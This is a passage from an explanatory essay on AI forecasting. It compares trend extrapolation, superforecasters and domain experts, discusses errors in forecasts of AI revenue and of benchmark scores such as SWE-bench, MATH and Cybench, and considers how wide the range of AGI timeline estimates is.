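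Forecasts based on trends can also be wrong. Many respondents expected the revenue of the leading AI companies to keep doubling or tripling each year. Even tripling from an up-to-date starting figure of \$6.4 billion would have given only \$19.2 billion, and the actual figure was \$30.4 billion. On SWE-bench Verified, some people reasoned that scores usually climb quickly to the top once they start to rise, and their forecasts were too high. AGI also has no series of past values to extend, so someone has to choose a measure to stand for it, and that choice is a matter of opinion.

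The argument for relying on superforecasters is that they were unusually accurate about world politics for several years running, which is hard to explain by luck. They are also careful, spending a median of 90 minutes on each of the panel's surveys. But most of their record concerns events in the near future, in a subject with many precedents. They have not clearly been more accurate than the specialists on AI. Their forecast for the mathematics olympiad was off by five more years than the specialists' forecast, and both groups' forecasts were too low for MATH, MMLU and QuALITY. The choice between the two groups seldom matters much, though, since Murphy and colleagues found that they mostly agree.

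Specialists are better placed to judge what a test leaves out. A trend line can show that a model will soon complete eight-hour programming tasks, but someone who knows the work has to judge whether those tasks resemble a programmer's job. Experts can also notice when a method is nearing its limits or a new one is about to become important, although the Oxford poll's respondents did not identify the approaches that later succeeded. Experts are least reliable on dates, which change with the wording of the question, and recent short-range forecasts have underestimated the pace of progress more often than they have overestimated it.

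The trend is the best starting point for forecasting a measured quantity over the next year or two, and a forecaster should need a specific reason to depart from it. Superforecasters are most useful for well-defined events with no trend to follow. None of these methods has a record of success on AGI, so the width of the panel's range (2039 to 2065, even assuming AGI arrives this century) deserves more attention than its midpoint. The panel's members underestimated some test scores, but that alone is not a reason to move their 2050 estimate earlier, since many of them may share Erdil's doubt that such scores show how close AGI is.

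Experts' reasons are often more useful than the dates they predict, because readers can test a reason sooner. Murphy and colleagues ask panellists to explain their forecasts, and experts wrote 92 words on average. Respondents' explanations also revealed a second cause of the low Cybench forecasts. According to Epoch AI, many respondents thought companies would avoid publishing high hacking scores for fear of scrutiny. That belief was wrong about 2025, so forecasters can drop it next time.
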